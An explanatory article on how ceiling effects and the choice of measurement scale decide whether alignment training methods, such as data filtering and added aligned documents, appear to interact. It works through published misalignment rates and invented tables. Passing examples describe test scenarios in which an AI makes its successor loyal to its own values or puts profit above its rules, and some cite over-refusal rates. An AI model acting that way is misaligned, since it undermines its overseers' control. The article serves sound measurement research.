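# Ceiling Effects and the Choice of Scale When Testing Whether Alignment Training Methods Interact

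## What does it mean for two training methods to interact, and why does the measure matter?

Alignment training is the set of methods developers use to make an AI model behave as they intend, for instance by declining dangerous requests or leaving its human overseers in control. Developers usually combine several methods. They may remove certain documents from the text a model learns from, fine-tune the model on examples of good conduct, and then train it further on people's preferences between answers. Two methods interact when the effect of one depends on the presence of the other. Suppose that removing documents cuts a model's rate of bad behaviour by 10 percentage points on its own, and by 20 points when developers also use preference training. The two methods interact when the effect is measured in percentage points, but the same results may show no interaction on another scale.

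### The stages at which developers shape behaviour

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the stages of building a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers first collect and clean a very large body of text, and can filter out harmful content or dangerous knowledge. In pretraining, the model learns general knowledge and patterns of language from billions or trillions of examples. This produces a base model, which developers then adapt in post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, they train it on a chosen set of examples, such as questions paired with good answers. Two other methods are forms of preference training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers reward answers that people prefer and penalise answers that people do not. Direct preference optimisation trains the model directly on pairs of better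 and worse answers. Finally, a company that puts the model into a product usually adds a system prompt, a block of standing instructions that comes before the user's first message.

A training factor is anything in this sequence that an experimenter varies. A system prompt doesn't change the model's weights (the internal numbers that training adjusts), so it is training only in a loose sense, but an experimenter can add or remove it like any other factor.

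In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) varied several factors in one study. They trained models from scratch on different mixtures of text about AI, compared each model before and after supervised fine-tuning and preference training, and tested the finished models with and without a system prompt. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI isolated one factor, safety training. They built two models with the same architecture, pretraining text and post-training recipe apart from the safety training. One learned to refuse harmful requests outright, while the other learned to give the most helpful answer that safety policy allows. They also compared two released models, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, but those also differ in data, architecture and general ability, so a gap between them is much harder to attribute to the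 safety training.

### From answers to a rate

Researchers need a number to find out what a factor does. Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, treat a safety test as a set of prompts and a scorer that turns each answer into a judgement. The scorer is usually another AI model with a written rubric. In the simplest case, it gives each answer a 0 or a 1, and the average over all prompts is a rate.

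The refusal rate is the share of requests that a model declines. A high rate is good on harmful requests and bad on innocent ones, so developers tend to report both rates. For harmful prompts, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives a "harmless response rate", the share of prompts on which the model's answer did not assist the harm. This differs slightly from a refusal rate because it also counts harmless partial answers. The rate was 94.67% without a system prompt and 99.53% on Anthropic's own chat site, where the model runs with one. The over-refusal rate, the share of benign prompts that the model declined, rose from 0% to 0.34%. The system prompt therefore improved the first score and worsened the second.

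The misalignment rate is the share of test cases in which a model takes the action, or gives the answer, that the test counts as misaligned. To measure it, Tice and colleagues had an AI model, Claude Opus 4.5, generate 4,174 short scenarios from texts on AI safety, each with one aligned and one misaligned option. In one scenario, an AI system has to design its own successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' specification or to the system's own values. Models can be sensitive to wording and to which option comes first, so the researchers asked every question in eight formats (four wordings, each with the options in both orders) and averaged the results.

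### Four cells and a difference of differences

The smallest experiment that can reveal an interaction has two factors with two levels each. For example, one factor could be whether the pretraining data is filtered, and the other whether the model receives preference training. This gives four combinations, or cells, and each needs its own model. Training them takes a lot of computing when one factor is pretraining. A single pretraining run in the study by Tice and colleagues took about 20,000 hours of computing on H100 chips.

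Here are some invented misalignment rates for the four cells.

| | No preference training | Preference training |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered data | 70% | 50% |
| Filtered data | 60% | 30% |

A simple effect is the effect of one factor while the other stays fixed. Without preference training, filtering lowers the rate from 70% to 60%, a change of −10 percentage points. Percentage points measure the difference between two percentages, whereas relative to the starting rate, the same change is a fall of about 14%. With preference training, filtering lowers the rate from 50% to 30%, a change of −20 points.

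The interaction is the difference between these simple effects, −20 − (−10) = −10 points. Comparing the effects of preference training gives the same figure, since it changes the rate by −20 points on unfiltered data and by −30 on filtered data. Filtering alone removes 10 points and preference training alone removes 20, so if the effects added, the two together would bring the rate from 70% down to 40%. The actual rate is 30%.

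Medical researchers, who often test two treatments in one trial, use the same arithmetic. *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials* writes the interaction as

p₁₁ − p₁₀ − p₀₁ + p₀₀

where p₁₁ is the rate with both treatments, p₁₀ and p₀₁ are the rates with one treatment only, and p₀₀ is the rate with neither. With the invented numbers this is 30 − 60 − 50 + 70 = −10. The minus sign means that the combination lowers misalignment by more than the separate effects would suggest. On a test that counts aligned answers instead, the same result would come out as +10.

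The formula combines four estimates, so the error in each contributes to the error in the interaction. With 1,000 independent test cases per cell, each rate in the table has a standard error of about 1.5 points, and the interaction has a standard error of about 3. An interaction of −10 would be hard to explain by sampling error alone, but one of −4 could plausibly be due to chance. These standard errors reflect only the choice of test cases. Two training runs with the same recipe can also differ, and adding test cases doesn't reduce that variation.

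### Odds and log-odds

A change in a rate can be expressed in log-odds as well as in percentage points. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, p/(1 − p). A misalignment rate of 70% corresponds to odds of 0.7/0.3, which means the model gives about 2.33 misaligned answers for every aligned one. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, here about 0.85. A rate of 50% has odds of 1 and log-odds of 0, and rates below 50% have negative log-odds.

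| Cell | Misalignment rate | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither factor | 70% | 2.33 | 0.85 |
| Filtering only | 60% | 1.50 | 0.41 |
| Preference training only | 50% | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Both factors | 30% | 0.43 | −0.85 |

On this scale, filtering has a simple effect of −0.44 without preference training and −0.85 with it, so the interaction is −0.41. Clinical researchers often report the same comparison as a ratio of odds ratios, which is about 0.67 here. A ratio of 1 would mean no interaction.

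Filtering does more here when preference training is also present, whether the effect is measured in percentages or log-odds. The two scales would be expected to agree because the rates are mid-range. Rohrer and Arslan (2021), writing for psychologists in *Precise Answers to Vague Questions*, point out that percentages and log-odds agree closely when probabilities are near 50%. They diverge at higher and lower probabilities because log-odds stretch differences near 0 and 1. A rise from 50% to 60% adds 0.41 to the log-odds, whereas a rise from 89% to 99%, also 10 points, adds about 2.5.

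### Needing both factors, or either one

Researchers who test for an interaction mostly want to know how the methods work together. *Measuring additive interaction using odds ratios* describes a useful distinction from epidemiology between statistical and biological interaction. Statistical interaction is a departure from some formula for combining effects, so it depends on which formula is used. Biological interaction occurs when two or more factors act interdependently to produce or prevent an outcome.

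Two forms of joint action matter most for alignment training. In conjunctive dependence, a model behaves safely on a test case only when two factors are both present. In redundancy, either factor alone is enough to produce safe behaviour on the test case.

Suppose again that the misalignment rate is 70% with neither factor. Under pure conjunctive dependence, each factor alone leaves the rate at 70% and the two together lower it to 30%, so the interaction is −40 points. Under pure redundancy, either factor alone lowers the rate to 30% and adding the other changes nothing, so the interaction is +40 points. Real tests mix these patterns with others, so a modest interaction such as −10 points does not identify either one.

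The difference matters because developers often check whether a method is worth keeping by removing it from the full recipe and testing again. Under conjunctive dependence, removing either method returns the rate to 70%, so an error in one training stage undoes the work of the other. Under redundancy, removing either method changes nothing, so a developer could easily conclude that each one is useless and drop both, which would return the rate to 70%.

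Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, found something close to each pattern in a toy setting. Their models assigned crews to trading ships and could either follow a charter of rules, which stands in for aligned behaviour, or maximise profit. The study varied midtraining, an extra stage after pretraining in which the model learns from documents about the charter, and the content of the later fine-tuning. When the fine-tuning examples demonstrated five of the charter's seven rules, models followed those five about equally well with or without the charter documents. On the two rules that the fine-tuning never demonstrated, midtraining raised compliance from 19% to 53% in one of the models, GLM-4.5-Air. Whether midtraining appears redundant therefore depends on which test cases the researcher includes.

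When the fine-tuning examples fitted both motives equally well, models with charter midtraining chose the charter's option 90% of the time, but this behaviour was fragile. Replacing 164 of the 8,192 examples (2%) with ones that favoured profit reduced the rate to 13%. In that arm of the study, good behaviour needed both the midtraining and fine-tuning data that did not favour profit. The charter behaviour does not always require midtraining, though, since explicit demonstrations worked well without it.

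### The score and the disposition behind it

The arithmetic so far uses scores, but researchers usually want to know about the latent disposition, the unobserved tendency to behave safely that they hope a score reflects. Social scientists call such a quantity a construct. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains a construct as a theoretical quantity that cannot be measured directly, unlike a person's height.

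Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) explain in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* that we can conclude from a model's higher score that it refuses harmful requests more consistently only if we have reason to think that one underlying tendency produced the passes and fails. They checked this for HarmBench, a widely used safety test, with results from 81 models on 398 test items. A statistical model with three separate underlying abilities (for direct requests, for requests embedded in a longer scenario, and for copyrighted text) predicted held-out results better than the best statistical model with only one. If that is right, a HarmBench score reflects several dispositions, and one training method may act on some of them while another acts on the rest.

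Scores can also change when the model's behaviour does not. When Khan and Hadfield-Menell ran the same set of answers through five scorers, the share counted as unsafe ranged from about 0.12 to 0.97. Prompt wording also affects scores. Yuan and colleagues show OpenAI's o3 fully answering a technical question about igniting fireworks material, then refusing a more suspiciously worded request for the same information. A test with mostly suspiciously worded prompts would give o3 a higher refusal rate than a test with mostly neutral ones.

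Even with one disposition, a good scorer and a sensible set of prompts, researchers still have to assume some relationship between the disposition and the score. The usual assumption, which Rohrer and Arslan describe, comes from logistic regression, a standard statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes. The model assumes an unobserved propensity that can take any value, and converts it into a probability using an S-shaped curve that is almost straight in the middle and flattens towards 0 and 1. The propensity is measured in log-odds, which is the main reason to consider log-odds as a scale. But the curve is an assumption, and nobody has observed it for a language model's tendency to behave safely.

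The −10 points in the invented example came from four rates, but the researcher probably wanted to know whether filtering the pretraining data changes how much preference training shifts the model's disposition. Two factors could each shift the disposition by a fixed amount, regardless of the other, and still change the rate by unequal amounts, because the number of test cases close to the line between a safe and an unsafe answer differs from cell to cell. Two factors can also depend on each other in the disposition and yet have effects on the rate that add up exactly, or produce rates so close to perfect that no difference is visible. Drawing a conclusion about the disposition from the −10 therefore requires an assumption about how the disposition relates to the rate, and different assumptions can give different answers.

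## Why can the same results show an interaction on one scale and none on another?

Testing for an interaction means comparing two gaps, and a change of scale can alter one gap more than the other. If the conversion is a straight line, as from kilometres to miles, every gap changes by the same factor and equal gaps stay equal. If the conversion is a curve, the factor depends on where the gap lies on the scale. Two gaps that match on one scale will then usually differ on the other, even though the conversion keeps the values in the same order.

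*On the interpretation of removable interactions* (Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of a driver covering 100 km. Speeding up from 40 to 50 km/h saves 30 minutes, while speeding up from 60 to 70 km/h saves only about 14. The two factors are the starting speed and the extra 10 km/h. There is no interaction in speed, because the driver adds 10 km/h in both cases, but there is a large one in travel time. Both measurements are correct, and dividing 100 km by either one gives the other.

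The conversion from a rate to log-odds is also a curve. Its slope at a rate p is 1/(p(1 − p)), which is smallest at 50% and grows as the rate approaches 0% or 100%. Subtracting 1 from the log-odds lowers a misalignment rate of 50% by 23 points, to 27%, but lowers a rate of 10% by only 6 points, to 3.9%. A training factor that always shifts the log-odds by the same amount will therefore seem to weaken, when measured in percentage points, as other factors lower the rate.

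A claim that two factors don't interact depends on the scale as much as a claim that they do. If both factors have some effect and their effects are additive on one scale, they usually won't be additive on a nonlinear transformation of that scale.

### Loftus's argument about memory

The psychologist Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, worked out what this means for experiments that measure probabilities. He assumed that memory researchers care about the probability of a correct answer only because it reflects something they cannot observe, such as the quality of the information a person has stored. Most theories of memory assume only that better information makes a correct answer more likely, without specifying how much more likely.

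Loftus imagined an experiment in which people try to recall something after 5 or 20 seconds, under two conditions. Recall is better in condition 1, gets worse with time in both, and drops further in condition 2. A researcher would probably conclude that people store better information in condition 1, that the information decays, and that it decays faster in condition 2. The order of the recall probabilities supports the first two conclusions whatever the shape of the curve relating stored information to recall, but the third depends on that shape. Loftus drew four possible curves for the same results. The information decayed faster in condition 2 with two of them, equally fast in both conditions with another, and more slowly in condition 2 with the last.

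Invented numbers make this easier to check.

| | Recall after 5 s | Recall after 20 s | Fall in points | Fall in log-odds | Fall in odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Condition 1 | 90% | 80% | 10 | 0.81 | 5.00 |
| Condition 2 | 69% | 50% | 19 | 0.81 | 1.25 |

If the quality of information is proportional to the percentage recalled, people forget about twice as fast in condition 2. If quality is the log-odds of recall, they forget equally fast in both conditions. If it is the odds, they forget four times as fast in condition 1. All three assumptions fit the four recall rates perfectly, so repeating the experiment with more people would not help choose between them.

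Loftus's premise applies fairly directly to alignment training, with the model's disposition in place of memory. It fits less well when the rate itself matters, for example when a developer wants to know how many bad answers users will see.

An interaction is removable if some order-preserving change of the measurement scale removes it. The change must be strictly order-preserving, as Rohrer and Arslan point out, because a conversion that gave every cell the same value would remove every effect, including any interaction. Most interactions in a two-by-two experiment are removable. The main exception is a crossover interaction, in which a factor's effect changes direction.

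Wagenmakers and colleagues regard ceiling and floor effects as one case of a more general problem, although researchers tend to associate it with scores near 0% or 100%. The driving example, for instance, involves no ceiling or floor. Wagenmakers and colleagues also found that few psychologists knew about the problem. None of the 14 popular introductory statistics textbooks they checked mentioned that a change of scale can remove an interaction. When they showed 100 people, mostly psychology students and academics, a graph of a removable interaction with a conclusion about an underlying mental process, only four recognised the problem.

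A change of scale can also reverse an interaction, and the reversal need not be due to sampling error. Rohrer and Arslan simulated a company of 10,000 employees that tests whether mentoring stops people from quitting. Mentoring lowers the quitting rate from 4.5% to 1.1% among remote workers (3.4 points) and from 46.0% to 32.1% among on-site workers (13.9 points), so it appears to work much better on site. In log-odds, the effect is −1.46 for remote workers and −0.59 for on-site workers, so it appears to work much better remotely. The 95% intervals for the two interactions both exclude zero, so a researcher could report either conclusion as statistically well supported.

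### Filtering and added documents in one experiment

An alignment training experiment by Tice and colleagues shows the same problem in real data. They tested whether models pick up bad behaviour from what people write about AI. Their models were small by current standards, with 6.9 billion parameters (weights). Each one trained on about 500 billion tokens (pieces of words) of general web text, then on another 50 billion tokens of higher-quality data in a midtraining stage.

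One factor was filtering. The researchers used keywords to find documents about AI, including any that named an AI company or a fictional machine such as HAL 9000, and any that combined a word like "robot" with a word like "dangerous". They flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data and 7.9% of the midtraining data, and replaced the flagged documents with repeats of others to keep the amount of text the same. They deliberately made the keyword list broad, so filtering removed much neutral writing about AI as well as the stories of AI going wrong.

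The other factor was added documents about well-behaved AIs. The researchers had language models write research papers, news articles, stories and other texts in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice, takes the aligned option and explains why it avoided the alternative. These documents made up about 1% of the training data.

The researchers based 2,671 of the 4,174 two-choice test questions on articles, essays and podcasts about AI safety, and the other 1,503 on a textbook, *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*. They generated an average of about 2,800 aligned documents for each article question and none for the textbook questions, so they could test whether the effect would spread to situations the documents did not target. To check that the options were clear, they gave the questions to a much stronger model, GPT-5.2. It chose the misaligned option less than 1% of the time when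 told to be helpful, harmless and honest, and 99% of the time when told to answer as a misaligned AI would.

Each condition had only one training run. The team lacked the resources to repeat runs with different random seeds, though it cites other research suggesting that training is fairly stable across seeds. The model with neither factor also started from a checkpoint that an earlier project had pretrained. Part of any difference between conditions could therefore come from differences between the runs rather than from filtering or documents.

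### The article questions on four scales

Here are the misalignment rates on the article questions before any post-training, which later shrank the gap between filtered and unfiltered models.

| | No added documents | Added documents |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered data | 44.7% | 9.2% |
| Filtered data | 30.9% | 4.2% |

Filtering lowers the rate by 13.8 points without the added documents and by 5.0 points with them. The interaction is −5.0 − (−13.8) = +8.8 points, with a rough standard error of 2.6. Because the interaction is positive, the two methods look partly redundant in percentage points.

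In log-odds, the four cells are −0.21 (neither), −0.80 (filtering only), −2.29 (documents only) and −3.13 (both). Filtering has an effect of −0.59 without the documents and −0.84 with them, so the interaction is −0.25, with a rough standard error of 0.29. This interaction has the opposite sign from the one in percentage points, and filtering seems to do slightly more when the documents are present. But the estimate is smaller than its standard error, so it is only weak evidence of an interaction. The data are best read as showing a clear interaction in percentage points and no detectable one in log-odds.

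Both standard errors are rough because they treat the four cells as independent. They come from the errors that Tice and colleagues report for each rate, rounded to the nearest point, which reflect how much the rate varied across the eight question formats. Every model answered in the same eight formats, so if one format tends to raise misalignment in all the models, part of the error cancels when one rate is subtracted from another, and the true error is smaller than the estimate. Variation between training runs makes the true error larger, but it can't be estimated from one run per cell.

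Ratios are another natural choice, but the result depends on whether they compare shares of misaligned or aligned answers. Filtering alone multiplies the share of misaligned answers by 0.69, a 31% cut. When the documents are also added, filtering multiplies that share by 0.46, a 54% cut. For aligned answers, filtering alone raises the share from 55.3% to 69.1%, a 25% increase, but with the documents it raises the share from 90.8% to 95.8%, an increase of less than 6%.

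| Scale | Effect of filtering alone | Effect of filtering with added documents | Where filtering does more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | −13.8 | −5.0 | Alone |
| Ratio of aligned answers | ×1.25 | ×1.06 | Alone |
| Ratio of misaligned answers | ×0.69 | ×0.46 | With documents |
| Log-odds | −0.59 | −0.84 | With documents |

The two ratios disagree because the same 5 points are more than half of 9.2% but only about a twentieth of 90.8%. Medical statisticians have argued over this issue for decades. Huitfeldt (2022), in *Mindel C. Sheps*, traces it to Sheps's 1958 paper "Shall we count the living or the dead?" Sheps observed that the percentage increase in survivors and the percentage decrease in deaths often give very different impressions of the same treatment. She thought there could be good reasons to prefer one in a given case, but the choice needs an argument about how the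 treatment works.

The scale also determines what misalignment rate we would expect from the model with both factors if they did not interact. The expected rate is 5.3% on the log-odds scale and 6.4% using ratios of misaligned answers, both fairly close to the actual 4.2%. In percentage points, it is 9.2 − 13.8 = −4.6%, which is impossible. Ratios of aligned answers give a result even further out of range, with the model giving aligned answers 113% of the time. Once the documents alone had brought misalignment down to 9.2%, filtering could not have removed another 13.8 points. Some positive interaction in percentage points was therefore certain before anyone trained the fourth model, so finding one is very little evidence about whether filtering and documents act on the same part of the model's disposition.

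The interaction on the article questions is removable. It is positive in percentage points and negative in log-odds, so it must be exactly zero on some scale in between. It is close to zero on the z-score scale, which psychologists often use for recognition tests. To convert a rate to a z-score, we treat it as the area under one tail of a bell curve and find how far out that tail begins. On this scale, filtering has an effect of −0.37 without the documents and −0.40 with them.

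Tice and colleagues did not calculate an interaction, but they compared the models with added documents and concluded that filtering offers only "marginal gains" that don't justify the trouble of filtering a large dataset. That is a fair description of a 5-point reduction next to the 35.5 points that the documents remove from the unfiltered model. But filtering also eliminated more than half of the remaining misaligned answers, and someone who measured it that way might well disagree. The paper's broader finding, that the documents alone produced a lower misalignment rate than filtering alone (9.2% against 30.9%), holds on any scale that preserves order.

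### The textbook questions

The same four models produced these misalignment rates on the textbook questions.

| | No added documents | Added documents |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered data | 39.6% | 5.9% |
| Filtered data | 21.7% | 4.0% |

They resemble the article rates, but the log-odds interaction changes sign.

| Scale | Effect of filtering alone | Effect of filtering with added documents | Where filtering does more |
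|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | −17.9 | −1.9 | Alone |
| Ratio of aligned answers | ×1.30 | ×1.02 | Alone |
| Ratio of misaligned answers | ×0.55 | ×0.68 | Alone |
| Log-odds | −0.86 | −0.41 | Alone |

The interaction is +16.0 percentage points, with a rough standard error of 2.5. In log-odds it is +0.45, with a rough standard error of 0.29, compared with −0.25 on the article questions.

On all four scales, filtering now does less when the documents are present, but this result still depends on the choice of scale. Another standard measure is the odds of an aligned answer, which is the number of aligned answers a model gives for every misaligned one. Filtering alone raises the odds from 1.5 to 3.6, an increase of about 2. With the added documents, it raises them from about 16 to 24, an increase of 8. On this scale, filtering does much more when the documents are present.

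The interaction in log-odds changes sign between the two sets of questions, but this is probably not worth explaining. If filtering had the same log-odds effect with and without the documents, the model with both factors would have a misalignment rate of 5.3% on the article questions and 2.6% on the textbook questions. The actual rates are 4.2% and 4.0%. Each differs from its prediction by little more than one percentage point and has a standard error of about one point. The gap between the two log-odds interactions, −0.25 and +0.45, is also less than twice its rough standard error, although a real difference is possible because the researchers wrote documents only for the article questions.

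Pooling the two sets makes the contrast even clearer. Over all 4,174 questions, filtering changes the log-odds by −0.68 without the documents and by −0.70 with them, so the two methods' effects are almost perfectly additive on that scale. In percentage points, the effect of filtering shrinks from −15.3 without the documents to −3.9 with them. A researcher would report that the methods work independently if they looked only at the log-odds, but that the documents make filtering largely unnecessary if they looked only at the percentages.

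Tice and colleagues also trained a pair of models, one filtered and one unfiltered, that saw the documents only during midtraining. Filtering lowered misalignment in this pair from 6.0% to 2.3% on the article questions and from 4.3% to 0.8% on the textbook questions. Compared with the effect of filtering alone, the interactions in percentage points are again positive, at +10.1 and +14.4, while the log-odds interactions are both negative, at −0.41 and −0.86. The log-odds figures deserve little weight, because an error of half a percentage point on a rate of 0.8% could put its log-odds between −5.8 and −4.3. The timing of the documents may matter more than the scale or the measurement error. Another pair saw the documents only in a short stage after midtraining, and its filtered model was slightly more misaligned than its unfiltered one, so that interaction is a crossover.

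## Which interactions survive every change of scale?

An order-preserving change of scale can stretch or shrink the gaps between scores, but it can't change which score is higher. An interaction therefore survives every such change only if the order of the scores is enough to establish it. The clearest case is a crossover, where a factor's effect changes direction. *Interpretation of interaction* (Berrington de González and Cox, 2007) gives an example from a large British study of women's health. Among women of normal weight, those who had ever used one type of hormone replacement therapy had 1.54 times the endometrial cancer risk of those who had not. Among obese women, they had 0.67 times the risk. Expressing the risks in log-odds or percentage points would change the size of both effects, but the therapy would still be associated with higher risk in women of normal weight and lower risk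 in obese women.

### Why a crossover stays and other patterns can go

Suppose filtering lowers a misalignment rate from 50% to 40% without preference training but raises it from 20% to 30% with preference training. Let f be any strictly increasing function that converts these rates to a new scale. The change without preference training becomes f(40%) − f(50%), which is always negative, and the change with preference training becomes f(30%) − f(20%), which is always positive. The interaction is the second change minus the first, so it is positive on every such scale.

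If neither factor's effect ever reverses or disappears, some scale removes the interaction. The earlier invented rates were 70% with neither method, 60% with filtering, 50% with preference training and 30% with both. The effects would add up if the last value were 40, so the new scale leaves 70, 60 and 50 unchanged and gives a rate of 30% the value 40. This preserves the order of the rates, because 40 is still below 50, and filtering now has an effect of −10 with or without preference training. Any rising curve that maps the four rates to these values is a scale with no interaction.

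Garcia-Marques, Garcia-Marques and Brauer (2014), in *Buy three but get only two*, include a general proof by Geoffrey Iverson. If both methods always lower the rate, the cell with neither method (p₀₀) has the highest rate and the cell with both (p₁₁) has the lowest. Choose any values for the three highest rates that keep them in order, and then set

f(p₁₁) = f(p₁₀) + f(p₀₁) − f(p₀₀).

Since f(p₀₀) is larger than both f(p₁₀) and f(p₀₁), the result is smaller than either, so p₁₁ is still the lowest of the four rates, as required. The interaction is then zero by construction. If a method always raises the rate, we can swap the labels of its two levels and use the same argument.

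A scale built this way may have no other merit. Berrington de González and Cox think it is a mistake to remove an interaction by adopting a scale that is very hard to interpret. A cube root might remove the interaction, for instance, but it would rarely make sense unless the outcome was a volume. They also warn against counting only reversals as interactions, because reversals are relatively rare and researchers would overlook other interactions that matter. If an interaction is removable, the order of the results alone does not establish it, but someone with good reasons to prefer a particular scale could still believe in the interaction.

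### When one of the effects is zero

Pure conjunctive dependence and pure redundancy fall between these cases. In the invented example of conjunctive dependence, the rate is 70% in every cell except the one with both methods, where it is 30%. On any scale f, filtering alone has an effect of f(70) − f(70), which is zero, while filtering with preference training has an effect of f(30) − f(70), which is never zero. No change of scale can therefore remove the interaction. The same holds for redundancy, where the second method adds nothing to the first.

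This holds only if each method alone has exactly zero effect. Suppose each method alone lowered the rate from 70% to 69%, and both together lowered it to 30%. A scale that made the gap between 69% and 70% as wide as the gap between 30% and 69% would remove the interaction. That scale would be absurd, but it still counts as a change of scale because it keeps the rates in the same order.

Loftus classed such patterns as nonremovable. Wagenmakers and colleagues call them "borderline nonremovable", because researchers have to show statistically that an effect is zero, and a nonsignificant result doesn't show this. Bayesian methods can measure the evidence for an exact zero, although some Bayesians are reluctant to give exact equality any probability. A false zero is most likely when a test is so easy or so hard that it barely detects small differences. Wagenmakers and colleagues examined 66 significant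 two-by-two interactions published in *Psychology and Aging* in 2008 and classed 42 as borderline, 20 as removable and 4 as nonremovable. They had to judge nearly half of the 66 by eye, because the articles did not report all the necessary tests.

Sampling error can also produce an apparent crossover. Tice and colleagues found one between filtering and documents added after midtraining, but it depends on the difference between misalignment rates of 2.8% and 0.9% on the article questions, which is only about twice its rough standard error.

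### The smallest of the three effects

A two-by-two experiment has three effects: the average effect of each of the two factors, called its main effect, and the interaction. Garcia-Marques and colleagues show that a change of scale can always remove the smallest of the three, so they call that effect uninterpretable.

In the invented example, filtering has simple effects of −10 and −20 points. Its main effect is half their sum, −15, and the interaction, halved to put it in the same units, is half their difference, −5. The sum of two numbers is larger in absolute value than their difference if they have the same sign, smaller if they have opposite signs, and equal if one of them is zero. So the interaction is smaller than filtering's main effect exactly when filtering works in the same direction in both conditions. The same rule applies to preference training, whose main effect is −25. If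 an interaction is smaller than both main effects, there is no crossover in either factor, and some scale removes the interaction.

The smallest effect can also be a main effect. In an example from Garcia-Marques and colleagues, one row of a table contains the scores 16 and 1, and the other contains 4 and 4. The first row has the higher average, but taking base-2 logarithms changes the rows to 4 and 0, and 2 and 2, which have equal averages. The interaction remains because the columns still differ in the first row and not in the second. Size here means the difference between cell averages, so a highly significant effect can still be the smallest of the three.

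They also point out that the troublesome curve can lie between two steps of the process itself, not only between a disposition and its score. Imagine that having a running partner adds one weekly training run before a 5 km race, and registering early adds two. Runners with neither train twice a week and finish in 30 minutes. Those with only a partner train 3 times and finish in 25 minutes, those who only register early train 4 times and finish in 23, and those with both train 5 times and finish in 22. A partner therefore saves late registrants 5 minutes and early registrants only 1, even though the stopwatch is perfectly accurate and the effects on training are additive. The same problem would remain with a perfect measure of misalignment if, for example, two training methods both worked by strengthening one internal feature whose influence on behaviour levels off.

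One remedy is to design the experiment so that one main effect is small. Garcia-Marques and colleagues describe a memory study in which the penalty for similar-sounding words depended on how concrete the words were, but this interaction was the smallest effect. The researchers then repeated the experiment while participants kept saying "the" aloud, which removed the overall penalty. The interaction remained and was no longer the smallest effect. An alignment researcher could similarly look for a set of test cases on which one method makes little difference on average.

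### Three levels of each factor

Garcia-Marques and colleagues also recommend testing more than two levels of a factor. Suppose an experiment tests four amounts of some training data, each with and without filtering, and produces these misalignment rates.

| | Amount 1 | Amount 2 | Amount 3 | Amount 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 75% | 55% | 35% | 15% |
| Filtered | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% |

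Both rows fall in a straight line, one twice as steeply as the other. Garcia-Marques and colleagues consider it highly unlikely that a curved scale would turn additive effects into two straight lines with different slopes, since the underlying effects would have to exactly cancel the scale's curvature.

That is a reasonable argument from plausibility, but the order of the rates doesn't rule out a scale with no interaction. If the top row has the values 42, 35, 30 and 10, and the bottom row has 32, 25, 20 and 0, every rate keeps its place in the order and filtering has an effect of −10 in every column. Such a scale exists for any two-row table, however many columns it has, as long as neither factor's effect ever reverses or disappears.

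With three levels of both factors, order can rule out additivity even when there is no crossover. The relevant condition comes from additive conjoint measurement, a theory that Luce and Tukey set out in 1964 for testing whether two factors combine additively on some scale. Write (a1, b2) for the score in the cell with level 1 of factor a and level 2 of factor b. The double cancellation condition is:

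If (a1, b2) ≥ (a2, b1) and (a2, b3) ≥ (a3, b2), then (a1, b3) ≥ (a3, b1).

Additivity requires this because it makes each cell a sum of two effects. The two premises then become a1 + b2 ≥ a2 + b1 and a2 + b3 ≥ a3 + b2. Adding them and cancelling a2 and b2 from both sides gives a1 + b3 ≥ a3 + b1.

Here is an invented table of misalignment rates that violates the condition.

| | No documents (b1) | Some documents (b2) | Many documents (b3) |
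|---|---|---|---|
| No filtering (a1) | 70% | 60% | 35% |
| Partial filtering (a2) | 55% | 45% | 30% |
| Full filtering (a3) | 50% | 25% | 10% |

Rates fall along every row and down every column, so there is no crossover. Adding some documents alone brings the rate to 60%, and partial filtering alone brings it to 55%, so the first step of documents lowers the rate less than the first step of filtering. For a model that already has some documents and partial filtering, the second step of documents also lowers the rate less than the second step of filtering (to 30% against 25%). If the effects were additive on any scale, both steps of documents together would have to lower the rate less than both steps of filtering. But many documents alone bring the rate to 35% and full filtering alone only to 50%, so the effects are not additive on any scale.

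The first two comparisons and the last one contradict each other on every order-preserving scale, so this interaction is nonremovable. Each two-by-two table taken from these nine cells can be made additive on some scale, but no single scale makes them all additive. The contradiction arises because full filtering adds little to partial filtering when there are no documents (55% to 50%) and much more when there are some (45% to 25%).

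Larger tables allow more checks. A four-by-four table contains 16 three-by-three tables, a five-by-five table contains 100, and both also allow checks of conditions that involve more cells. But the models are expensive to train. Tice and colleagues put the cost of training one of theirs from scratch at about $35,000, so the nine needed for a three-by-three table would cost about $315,000. Varying one factor after pretraining would be much cheaper, because it would require only three pretraining runs.

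### Testing the order when rates are noisy

The violation in the invented table depends on two gaps of 5 points, 60% against 55% and 30% against 25%. With 1,000 independent test cases per cell, each gap is a little more than twice its standard error. If the true order of either pair were reversed, there would be no violation. Moving the 60% and the 55% just past 57.5%, so that they swap order, makes the whole table additive on some scale.

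Dunn and Anderson (2024) developed a statistical test for removable interactions, which later appeared in a journal issue as *The monotonic linear model* (2026). They argue that the lack of such a test had kept researchers from using Loftus's distinction. The model treats each cell average as the output of an unknown increasing curve applied to the sum of the two factors' effects. The test finds the model-consistent averages closest to the data, then checks whether the remaining misfit is larger than sampling error would usually cause. In a two-by-two table, only a crossover or an exact zero can produce any misfit, but in a three-by-three table, violations of double cancellation can too.

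Birnbaum (1982) criticised an earlier study for finding the transformation that best removed an interaction and then running an ordinary significance test on the transformed scores. The researchers had estimated the transformation from the same data, but they calculated the test as though they had not.

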